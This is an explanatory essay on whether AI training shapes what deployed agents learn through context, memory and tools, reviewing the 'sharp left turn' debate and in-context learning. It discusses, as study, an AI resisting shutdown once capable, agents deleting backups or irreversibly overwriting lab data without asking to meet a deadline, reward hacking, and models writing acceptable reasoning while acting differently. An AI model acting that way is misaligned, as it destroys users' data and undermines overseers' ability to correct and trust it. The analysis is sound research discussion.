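# Does training feedback on tool use, retrieval and context limit what AI systems learn in deployment?

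## How a language model gains abilities during and after training

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next, picking one and adding it to the text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers give a model its abilities by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its continuations are useful. They normally stop adjusting these numbers before deployment, the period when customers use the model.

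A deployed model can still get better at a job by working from a manual that somebody pastes in, searching the web, running programs, and keeping notes that it can read the next day. Researchers in AI safety care about this because developers use training to shape a model's behavior as well as its abilities, for example to make it honest or careful with other people's files. If AI systems gain a growing share of their abilities after training, it matters whether this good behavior extends to the new abilities. Some writers expect that it won't, and they point to human beings, who gained writing and physics through culture while their genes changed little. Others reply that developers also train the skills a model uses to improve in deployment.

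### Training

A model's weights, or parameters, are its adjustable numbers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to integers. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. Most developers publish little about how they arrive at their weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception and documents the making of six models. The largest has 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it chooses among about 250,000 possible tokens at every step. The file contains the model's information about grammar and capital cities, but not in a form that a person can read directly.

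Training finds good values for the weights by gradient descent, a very long run of small corrections. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, having got as far as "is", gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10. The training software turns this into a penalty called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the right token received, which here comes to 2.30. For each weight it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That slope is the gradient. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

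new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step. After the step, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.11, for a loss of 2.21. In practice, the software averages the slopes over many passages before each step, so a change that helps with one sentence but hurts a thousand others mostly cancels out.

Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous amount of text. The K2 Team's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, program code, mathematics, scientific papers and writing in many languages, and this stage took most of the computation. The objective throughout is to predict the next token, and doing this well requires learning a good deal. Knowing a programming language, for example, helps a model predict the next line of a program. Pretraining also produces in-context learning, the ability to get better at a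 task from instructions or examples in the text at hand, with no change to the weights. A purely pretrained model is not yet an assistant, and it may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is gradient descent on demonstrations of the behaviour that the developer wants. Developers use post-training to improve skills and to form character. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should act. A stable tendency that results from this training, such as asking before deleting files, is called a disposition. The stages of training can overlap.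 The K2 Team trained its model on records of agents at work before post-training began, during an intermediate stage of 1.9 trillion tokens that also taught it to handle passages of up to 512,000 tokens.

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a task, something gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and gradient descent makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model, one in each of five areas, including search and tool use. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm), and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and tested the result. The tests exposed gaps, such as trouble with agent software whose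 formats the model had not seen, and the team used a final round of training on demonstrations to close them. A score for the outcome doesn't measure how the model reached it, which becomes a problem when developers train models to use tools.

### One task, step by step

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that write their own instructions, attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating them continually. It also points out that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the model's input. For example, the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 stop in June 2026, so news of later events has to be supplied the same way.

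That input is the context, the text a model can use while it produces its answer. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and using the results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic describes Claude Code, its programming agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer runs an online shop on a program that no model was trained on. A test of the discount code fails, and she asks an agent to fix it.

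Before the model produces a word, the harness assembles the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex does this. The harness adds general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each part has a label that sets its priority, and the user's words rank below the operator's. All of this text is new, but the model's ability to understand it comes from the weights. Its tendency to respect the ranking does too, because a label is only more text until the model has been trained to act on it.

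The model cannot open a file by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format that names a tool and gives the details, in this case a search for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, appends the output to the context and runs the model again on the whole context. The file names in the output are new information, but the model's choice to search first and to try the word "discount" comes from its weights.

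Next the model requests a run of the test, which stops with an error because the program cannot reach Redis, a database that the shop relies on. The developer tells the agent that these tests need a local copy of Redis running and asks it to remember this. This fact about her project reaches the model through the context, while its general knowledge of how to start Redis comes from pretraining.

The second run gets further. The test expected a price of 90 and got 81. Those two numbers are new to the model, which draws on its weights to infer that a 10 per cent discount was taken twice from 100. The model requests the relevant files, finds the second deduction, writes an edit that removes it and requests another test run, which passes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for a failing test: run it, read the error, search, read the files, edit, run it again. When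 the model produces a message with no tool call, the harness hands control back to the user.

Before that, the agent writes a note. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's automatic memory keeps the user's preferences, corrections, decisions about the project, and pointers to information held elsewhere. It skips whatever the agent could work out again from the code, including the fixes themselves. So the agent records the Redis requirement but not the story of the double discount. The note's content is new, but the agent's judgement about what to record comes from the weights, steered by the harness's instructions.

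The next morning the developer opens a new session. The context is empty except for the start of the memory index, of which the harness loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. If the agent acts on the note, it starts Redis before its first test and avoids a failed run. It is then slightly better at this job, though its weights have not changed. In the terms of *Memento-Skills*, the model is constant while the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, changes with the contents of memory.

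In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights received verdicts on its results and corrections afterward, and stored both in an external memory. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. It still failed the other 62, so memory did not make up for everything the weights lacked.

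### Where a system can store what it learns

Researchers call lasting improvement of this kind continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it to cover updates to what the harness retains, to the weights, or to both. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also counts learning within a single session, so it distinguishes three levels: in the context, in an external store, and in the weights. The external store is worth splitting into notes and tools, because different people oversee them.

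| Place | How long it lasts | Who can read it | Who can change or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | One session, or less if the harness shortens it | The user, for the most part, and the service that runs the model | The user, by ending the session |
| Persistent memory | Until somebody edits or deletes it | In Claude Code, anyone with access to the user's files | The user and the agent |
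| Tools and harness | Until somebody changes the software or its settings | The user, and often a whole team | The user, the employer, the harness's developer, and the agent where it has permission |
| Weights | Until the developer replaces the model | Only the developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | The developer, though nobody can recall published copies |

The context is the least durable of these, and parts of it can be lost before a session ends. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one run. When a long task approaches the limit, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. Codex now encrypts part of the replacement, so the user cannot inspect everything that the model carries forward. The conversation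 can also outlast its session as a file. By default, Claude Code keeps unencrypted transcripts on the user's disk for 30 days, and a user who resumes an old session restores its context.

That monthly clean-up does not apply to memory files. They are plain text on one machine, so a user can open the file and delete any note they dislike. Anthropic describes both the agent's notes and the instruction files that users write as context, with no guarantee that the model will comply. If the developer of the shop wants to be sure that the agent never touches the payments folder, a permission rule in the harness blocks the action whatever the model outputs, whereas a note depends on the model's disposition to follow it.

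An AI system can also gain abilities through changes to its tools and harness. A team may connect the agent to a new database, or the agent may write a script that later sessions reuse. Claude Code loads skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of job. *Memento-Skills* describes an agent that maintains its own library of skills by retrieving a skill, acting on it, and rewriting it based on the feedback. Changes to the software around a model can also alter what the system will do for a given customer. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in the safeguards that block requests in areas such as biological weapons and computer intrusion.

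Changes to the weights have the widest effect because they affect every user of the model at once. Developers make most of these changes by training a successor, sometimes on records of how people used the current model. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe in-context learning and memory as already widely used, and changes to a deployed system's weights as still under research. That research includes test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its weights while it works.

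In the shop, every search, edit and note was an output of weights that the model's developer had trained. Training can also shape how an agent uses its notes. Experiments in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning can refine an agent's use of retained experience. Yet the same weights produced different behaviour on the second morning because the context contained different text. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system's safety properties can erode as such experience builds up. Do the dispositions a system acquired in training still govern what it does when it improves through its context, notes and tools?

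## Human culture and the comparison with AI training

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly a creature's success at passing on its genes, through its own offspring or through relatives who carry the same genes. Selection on this one measure gave human ancestors hunger, sexual desire and a brain that learns. People later used that brain to work out farming, chemistry and rocketry, with no further selection for those skills. They also invented contraception. Hardly anyone today eats or has sex in order to spread their genes, although anyone who has taken a biology class could reason their way to doing so.

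Nate Soares (2022) drew a forecast for AI from this history in *A central AI alignment problem*, written while he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He expects that some developer's system will one day do well far outside the situations its training covered, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that the good behaviour its developers instilled will not extend as far. Soares calls this the sharp left turn. It need not involve an AI that rewrites itself in ever faster cycles, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

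Soares argues that abilities would extend further than good behaviour because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, and a system that thinks badly fails at nearly all of them. Nothing comparable pulls every system toward the same goal. In his example, a company trains an AI to avoid wishful thinking and to let its operators shut it down. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids wishful thinking, because clear thinking helps with any goal. It is no longer willing to be shut down, because it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off.

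Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, made a similar argument the same year in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it can leave a wrong goal in place if that goal produces good behaviour in every situation that training covers. By his rough dating, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even then people did not immediately stop behaving in ways that served their genes. Contraception and much else arrived in one burst near the end, too fast for natural selection to respond. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer could watch a system behave well for most of its growth and still learn little about how it will behave near the end.

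Soares acknowledged that some critics attribute the human leap to culture alone and see no lesson in it for AI, but he declined to argue the point.

### Pope's arithmetic

The AI researcher Quintin Pope worked out that reply in detail in his April 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The essay drew further criticism when it later won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

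Pope compares two speeds of learning. Natural selection changes the genes of a species slightly, once per generation. An animal's brain changes throughout its life, but what it has learned disappears when the animal dies, and the next generation starts again. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

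Natural selection makes one update in that time. Now suppose that culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns:

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

Culture would then build up information about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats one brain update as worth one generation of selection, though Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. Even if culture preserved only one part in ten million, it would still build up information about 120 times as fast as the genes.

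On this account, brains had always learned far faster than genes, but what they learned was lost at each death until culture began to preserve a fraction of it. Human brains therefore did not have to improve suddenly. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development, because developers spend most of their computation on one large model rather than running millions of small learners for billions of steps each and then deleting them. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, and Pope cites a well-known design that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer. A later paper reported about the same performance with nearly all of the inner loop removed. Each new model does start from scratch, but it also uses several times the computation of its predecessor, so even perfect reuse of the earlier work would not produce a jump on the human scale.

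Pope concludes that a developer who wanted to repeat the human case by the same mechanism would have to do three things:

1. Build a learner inside the system whose own objective leaves out human values, just as the brain's reward circuits leave out genetic fitness.
2. Give that inner learner about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process that created it.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process. Natural selection does not step in when a teenager picks up a habit that will cost them descendants.

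He likens this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers learn nothing about fuel tanks from that.

Pope also argues that modern humans don't show what happens when a trained system meets a new environment. A person born today is a new learner, whose brain has been learning from modern surroundings since birth, so comparing that person with a distant ancestor means comparing two separate training runs. A released model with fixed weights, however, does carry its training into new surroundings. If Pope is right, we can learn little about such a model from the human case.

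None of this rules out very fast progress. Pope writes that it could happen if AI systems sped up AI research or sought out new training data for themselves, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He considers self-chosen data riskier, because feedback loops could carry a system away from human values in ways that are hard to foresee. He still expects today's methods for shaping behaviour to carry over with ordinary engineering work. For instance, researchers would need to retune some of the post-training for a model with built-in retrieval, and they would have one more component to track. This was a prediction, and Pope himself urged people to measure how often a new capability weakens an existing safeguard.

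### Animals that teach their young

In a 2023 comment on Pope's essay, Jan Kulveit objected that humans are not the only animals that pass on what they learn, since the young of many species copy their parents. He argued that if any species could have benefited from a huge amount of learning by keeping it from being lost at death, many species would have done so, and several would have built civilizations.

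Pope replied that in other animals these channels are already full. A lion cub learns to hunt by watching its mother, and its own cubs later learn the same technique from it. Each generation does better than it would on genes alone, but by a fixed amount, so after a hundred generations lions still hunt in much the same way. Each human generation passes on more culture than the one before, so the advantage keeps growing.

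This reply describes the difference between humans and lions without explaining it. Kulveit listed several candidate explanations for why humans took off, including life in large groups, competition to outwit one another, and selection against aggression. He thinks nobody knows which is right. Another candidate is that ideas became replicators, meaning things that spread by being copied, and that their copying rate crossed a threshold. Suppose 1,000 people know a technique, and everyone who knows it teaches it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 50 generations, about five people know it. If the average is 1.1, more than 117,000 do. Kulveit compares crossing the threshold to a virus's reproduction number rising from just below one to just above it.

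Another commenter defended Pope by citing *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. On a wide range of mental tests, four-year-old children do not score significantly better than chimpanzees of the same age, except on tasks they can solve by imitation. That fits the view that copying is what sets humans apart. Kulveit answered that culture has long been reshaping human biology, so tests on modern children cannot show which change came first.

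The choice between these explanations affects what developers should look for. Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the training process does. If Kulveit's threshold is the right explanation, a system could have no such part and still take off. For example, agents that build on each other's notes might reach a point where useful notes spread faster than they get lost. But Kulveit did not side with Soares either. He wrote that even if Pope's argument failed, that would not make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn.

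### Inference from a single case

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects to Pope's argument that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI if we understand why humans leapt ahead and that cause is absent from AI development. Mowshowitz thinks hardly any historical comparison would meet this standard. He also argues that if civilization had grown steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the history we actually have must count as a warning.

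Pope answered in terms of probability, and some made-up numbers show where the two men part. Call G the hypothesis that optimization has a general tendency to produce sudden leaps in ability that break alignment, and call H the leap that humans made. Bayes' rule says:

odds of G after seeing H = odds of G before × P(H if G is true) ÷ P(H if G is false)

Suppose someone gives G a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) and believes H was certain to happen if G is true. If they think H had only a 5 per cent chance without G, learning that H happened raises the odds of G to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. Pope thinks H was nearly inevitable even without G, because culture had so much wasted learning to recover. If the chance of H without G was 95 per cent, the probability of G rises only from 20 to 21 per cent. For the same reason, Pope regards Mowshowitz's steady world as close to impossible, which makes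 it a poor test.

Pope's reasoning is valid, but it depends on his explanation of the human leap, which Kulveit disputes. Someone undecided between them might give H a 50 per cent chance without G, and would end up at 33 per cent with it. An update about that size seems reasonable to me for a single, poorly understood case.

Mowshowitz also thinks the three conditions are too strict, because an inner learner does not need a billion-fold advantage if it is better at the things that matter, and supervision can be present and still fail. For example, natural selection never stopped acting on human culture. Monastic communities have few children and so limit their own growth. Mowshowitz thinks this pressure kept culture closer to genetic fitness when customs changed slowly, but worked less well as change sped up. Pope replied that his conditions were meant to describe only a repeat of the human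 case by the same mechanism, not every way an AI could go wrong. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it means that a system can outpace its supervisors without meeting the conditions.

### What culture needs besides transmission

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope covers only part of what makes culture powerful. He argues that people have to generate ideas, pass them on, select the ones that are true or useful, and keep building new ideas on them with no fixed end point. Pope's arithmetic deals with how much learning gets passed on. Language models already resemble humans in that respect, since they absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge. Byrnes expects a much bigger change from systems that can also select good ideas and keep building on them.

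His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved at chess in a similar way by playing against itself, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Mathematicians built their subject without that kind of check. They relied on their sense of whether an idea was coherent, which improved with practice.

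Byrnes had raised an earlier version of this point under Pope's essay. A system can teach itself in any field where it judges its own work better than it produces it, by making many attempts, scoring them and training on the best. Pope accepted in reply that language models could learn this way, up to the limit of their judgement. Byrnes's later essay disputes that limit, because the mathematicians' judgement grew along with their mathematics. The two also disagree about experiments. Pope's data route ties progress to gathering new evidence, whereas Byrnes argues that good judgement decides which experiments are worth running and how much anyone learns from them.

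In January 2025 Byrnes argued that no publicly available model could generate, select and accumulate knowledge to any significant degree in all three respects. A model might notice a mistake, but the correction lasted only as long as the context, while scientists can correct the next textbook. Agents with memory have since narrowed this gap. The agent in *Learning on the Job* kept corrections from one attempt to the next, and the one in *Memento-Skills* rewrites its own instructions after feedback. Both generate, select and accumulate on a small scale, but neither has shown the open-ended growth that Byrnes has in mind, and both depend on outside feedback to learn what worked.

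To replace the comparison with natural selection, Byrnes tells a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wants humans to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa, then leaves. She returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games, contraceptives and drugs that people take to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev stands for AI developers, a person's lifetime of learning for AI training, and her long absence for a period in which AI systems work things out without close supervision.

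The story does not depend on a billion-fold gap between two learners. Human brains are much the same as when Ev left, but people's own discoveries kept putting them in situations she had never tested. It is debatable how disappointed she should be. Byrnes reports a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not died out and that most people still want children. However, birth rates in most countries are below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised, and that AI developers may be too.

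Byrnes grants that developers have an advantage over Ev, because they can watch and inspect their systems and step in. There is also an argument that good dispositions should extend further than abilities do. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. If training gives a model preferences like that, they will apply to abilities it gains later. Byrnes takes this argument seriously but doubts that such preferences would hold up as a system's discoveries repeatedly changed its options and concepts. He leans toward pessimism but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

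A reader replied that AI improves gradually, so each generation of models should give some warning about the next. Byrnes answered that AI models had improved because people kept giving them more computation, better data and new training methods, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains and no outside help. He thought the smooth progress of AI models so far gives little evidence about what will happen when a system starts to improve as humans did.

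The remaining disagreement is about whether deployed AI contains a fast learner that its training does not shape. One commenter on Pope's essay asked whether a very long chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, already meets the three conditions. Another pointed out that gradient descent can act on the contents of a chain of thought, whereas natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. This commenter added that a model starts each chain with whatever it has learned about human values, a head start that a newborn brain lacks.

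An agent's searches, tool calls and notes also come from weights that developers have already trained, and developers can train again on the records. The reply that appeals to training feedback depends on developers actually doing this retraining, and on the training shaping what a model does with a new ability as well as how quickly it acquires one.

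## The argument from training feedback, premise by premise

Soares expects an AI system's abilities to outgrow the good behaviour that its developers instilled. The reply that appeals to training feedback has four steps, and each could fail separately:

1. Skill: a deployed model learns by means of skills that training gave it, such as reading a manual, searching and taking notes.
2. Disposition: when developers train those skills, they also instil habits about how to use them, and these are the habits they intended.
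3. Carry-over: those habits go on governing what the model does as its context, notes and tools accumulate.
4. Correction: developers see what their deployed systems do, and they retrain soon enough to fix what goes wrong.

If all four steps hold, deployment produces no unshaped gains. An unshaped gain is an ability that a system acquires in deployment and uses in ways its trained dispositions don't govern. If we compare natural selection to training, contraception was a gain of this kind.

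Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Pope, Nora Belrose, Beren Millidge and Paul Christiano, all AI researchers, argued for parts of it between 2022 and 2024. Byrnes, a critic, came closest to stating it in full in his 2025 review, which presented Pope's case alongside Millidge's and then listed the replies an optimist could make. Humans might stay involved at nearly every step, good motives might persist while a system learns, or developers might build in the right motives from the start. These replies match correction, carry-over and disposition fairly well.

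That list omits the skill step, the least controversial of the four. The step is also true of people. Every physicist learned physics with a brain that natural selection built, but that did not keep physics in the service of genetic fitness. If AI is different, it must be because of the other steps.

One candidate difference, noted by a commenter on Pope's essay, is that gradient descent can work on the record of what a learner did, while natural selection cannot. Suppose an agent finishes a task in 200 steps, and at step 140 it deletes a backup to free disk space. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training tends to make all 200 steps more likely, including the deletion. If a grader also checks the steps and the reasoning behind them, the developer can penalize the deletion and reward the rest.

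Developers may lose this option. The same commenter expected models to stop reasoning in human language, because it isn't the best medium for every problem. Another commenter thought it was a bad idea to train on a model's reasoning at all. The usual worry is that the model will learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it acts.

### A new program in the laboratory

Training might shape how well a system learns, what it learns, or the aim that the learned content serves.

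A biology laboratory buys new software for the instrument that measures its samples. A scientist gives an AI agent the 90-page manual, because the software came out after the agent's weights were fixed, and asks it to clear a backlog of measurements by morning. The agent uses skills from training to find the relevant pages and try a command on a test file, but the manual's content is new to it. According to page 61, a command called "reconcile" replaces the raw readings with corrected ones and keeps no copy. Does the agent still ask the scientist before it runs the command?

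Its developers wanted it to ask before doing anything that it can't undo. But if every such command in training contained the word "delete" or "erase", a habit of asking whenever those words appear would have earned the same reward, and "reconcile" is the first command on which the two habits differ. There is some reason to expect that it learned to ask before anything irreversible. A commenter on Byrnes's review argued that goals defined by concepts generalize further than goals tied to simple sensory signals. Genes have room to specify only the simple kind, such as a liking for sweetness. A language model learns what "irreversible" means during pretraining, so later training can attach a habit to the concept.

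If the agent runs the command without asking, it may have missed page 61, in which case it needs to get better at reading manuals. But if it wrote in its reasoning that the raw readings would be lost and went ahead anyway, it had the knowledge and the habit of asking failed. Or the scientist might have once approved the command for a spoiled batch, and the agent noted that "reconcile" was allowed, then applied the note to good data three weeks later. In that case, the agent was disposed to ask at the start, and carry-over failed.

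### What the reward pays for

Pope relies on the rule of thumb that training a model to take some action in some situation mainly makes it more likely to take similar actions in similar situations. He also thinks a model gets its values mostly from its training data, so changing its architecture or the procedure that adjusts its weights should have little effect on how nice it is. On this view, new abilities are safe to the extent that their uses resemble situations from training.

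In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope go further. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, gradient descent would repurpose the parts of the network that do the plotting, because using them for the task would improve the score. They also expect a model to learn human values early, because values have to be simple enough for children to pick up within a few years, and they expect an AI that learned morality first to want help staying moral as it became more powerful. A critic quotes and answers their main passages in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023).

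The critic replied that a capable AI could score well in training with a wide range of goals, provided it understood that a high score would serve them. Gradient descent would then make it better at scoring without changing its goals. Knowing what people want also doesn't make a system care about it. Christiano, who is much more hopeful than the critic, concedes the point about goals for systems above some level of ability.

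In the laboratory case, the pressure that Belrose and Pope count on to remove plots could also remove caution. Gradient descent removes whatever lowers the score. A secret plot might well do that, but so can stopping to ask. If training rewards an agent for finishing a backlog by morning and nobody grades how it got there, an agent that waits for a scientist to wake up will score lower than one that doesn't. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI share some of this concern. Their paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* warns that reinforcement learning can introduce unexpected misalignment through reward hacking and deception. So the disposition step depends on what developers choose to reward, and the general properties of gradient descent can't guarantee it.

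### Judging and doing

The main argument for carry-over comes from Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). It grew out of a conjecture in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings train a reward model, whose scores then train the language model. The conjecture was that the reward model usually performs better on unfamiliar cases than the language model does.

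Millidge thinks this reflects a general pattern in which judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often make a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model, which suggests that the larger model already contains most of what good judgement needs. Millidge attributes this to pretraining, since people write about values all the time. A judge can also be cautious and treat anything doubtful as bad, but an agent needs more than caution to reach a particular goal in an uncertain world.

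If Millidge is right, a model can be against destroying raw data before it has any skill with laboratory software.

But the conjecture was about the reward model, which developers don't normally release. The laboratory gets the language model, whose habits are supposed to be less reliable than the reward model's judgement in unfamiliar situations. Good judgement helps only if it controls what the model does. One could test this by asking the agent whether it would be all right to erase someone's readings without permission, then watching what it does when the disk is full and the deadline is close. If it answered well but behaved badly, Millidge's claim about judging could still be true, but the carry-over step would fail.

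Millidge acknowledges that a language model trained hard against a weaker reward model can find that model's blind spots, and that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He cited AI agents' struggles to show that acting is much harder than judging, but agents have become far more capable since 2024.

Byrnes raises a different difficulty. If a system becomes good at finding unexpected solutions, carry-over requires it to use that skill on the problem it was given, and not to find new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares has argued that the two can't be separated, because working things out in new areas involves thinking about one's own thinking, which leads a system to reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this, and would want to know how developers had trained the system before taking a firm view.

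### Breeding and retraining

Christiano argued for continued training in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky had assumed that good behaviour learned at a low level of intelligence would have to survive a drastic jump to a high one. Christiano sees no foreseeable way of building AI that requires such a jump, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases.

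He thinks that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. If people bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, he would expect them to succeed across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, similarly treats AI development as domestication, because people with foresight do the selecting and can favour docility. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that breeders control the surroundings where their animals grow up, much as developers choose a model's training text.

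Breeding has failures, though, because breeders select on the traits they look at, and other traits change unnoticed. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

Belrose and Pope also suggest that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. Their critic answers that when systems below human level oversee one another successfully, we learn little about whether they could oversee a system far above that level.

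Christiano's argument fits abilities that a model gains during training better than abilities it gains in the laboratory, because nobody adjusts the weights between rounds of training. If the agent overwrites the readings, its developer has to find out, which may never happen if the laboratory keeps its records private. The developer then has to retrain the model and the laboratory has to switch to the new version, and none of this recovers the readings. One of the *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* applies this point to the worst case, in which the mistake kills the people who would have done the retraining.

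Retraining can also introduce new problems. Pope thinks the long-run effects of training future models on the outputs of current ones are hard to predict, and records of deployed agents are such outputs. Developers may also lack the incentive to retrain for better behaviour. Christiano himself expects that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) argues that even if there were an easy technical way to control AI, competition and poor coordination could still lead to disaster.

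### Nothing escapes, or little does

The four steps can support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that trained dispositions govern every use of every ability a system gains in deployment. The weak one is that they fail to govern some uses, but these exceptions stay small and developers can correct them.

A single clear case would refute the strong conclusion. The agent would need to have shown the disposition in comparable tests, gained the ability after release, and then knowingly acted against the disposition. An agent that overwrites the readings because training rewarded it for meeting deadlines is not such a case, because it acted on its trained disposition, even though that disposition was the wrong one. The strong conclusion could therefore be true and still offer little reassurance, unless the disposition step also holds and developers instilled the habits they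 intended.

Isolated failures don't count against the weak conclusion, but bad habits that spread faster than retraining removes them do. Suppose deployed agents have 100 bad habits, stored in their notes and shared tools, and the number rises by 10 per cent a week as agents build on one another's work. After eight weeks there are 214. If retraining then removes 80 per cent of them, 43 remain, and the problem shrinks with each round. If the number rises by 25 per cent a week instead, there are 596 after eight weeks and 119 after retraining, so the problem gets worse even though retraining still removes 80 per cent. The weak conclusion would also fail if bad habits returned soon after each correction, or if agents did serious and permanent harm before anyone could step in.

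Pope and Christiano need only the weak conclusion. Pope allows for some interference between new capabilities and existing safeguards, and Christiano expects even careful breeding to break down eventually. Belrose and Pope hope for more, that control can continue indefinitely, though they also allow for corrections along the way.

Evidence in favour is harder to identify. If Byrnes is right that we can infer little about open-ended learning from progress so far, a good record among today's agents is weak evidence about later ones. A bad record would be stronger evidence, since a habit that breaks down after a few weeks of notes is unlikely to survive years of a system's own discoveries.

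## In-context learning as a product of pretraining

The skill step holds that a deployed model improves using skills it acquired in training. Learning from examples in the context is the simplest of these skills, and at first nobody trained models for it. When the context reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and few web pages look like this list.

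Text prediction rewards this kind of inference because a document usually keeps to one subject and one format. Biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A phrasebook pairs English with French on every line. A model that uses the first half of a page to work out what sort of page it is will predict the second half better, so gradient descent strengthens the computations that do this. Pretraining also gives a model a lot of practice, since nearly every token it learns to predict has text before it.

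### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described the skill as a calculation with Bayes' rule. Every candidate task gets a weight:

weight of a task = its frequency in training × the probability of the examples if that is the task

The prediction is then the weighted average of the tasks' predictions. Suppose that lists of people's occupations were four times as common in training as lists of their nationalities. Before any examples, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of occupations. If "Albert Einstein was German" is 100 times as probable in a nationality list as in an occupation list, one example shifts the odds to 25 to 1 in favour of nationalities, and a second one like it shifts them to 2,500 to 1. The claim is that the model's outputs come close to the result of this calculation, whether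 or not the model does it explicitly.

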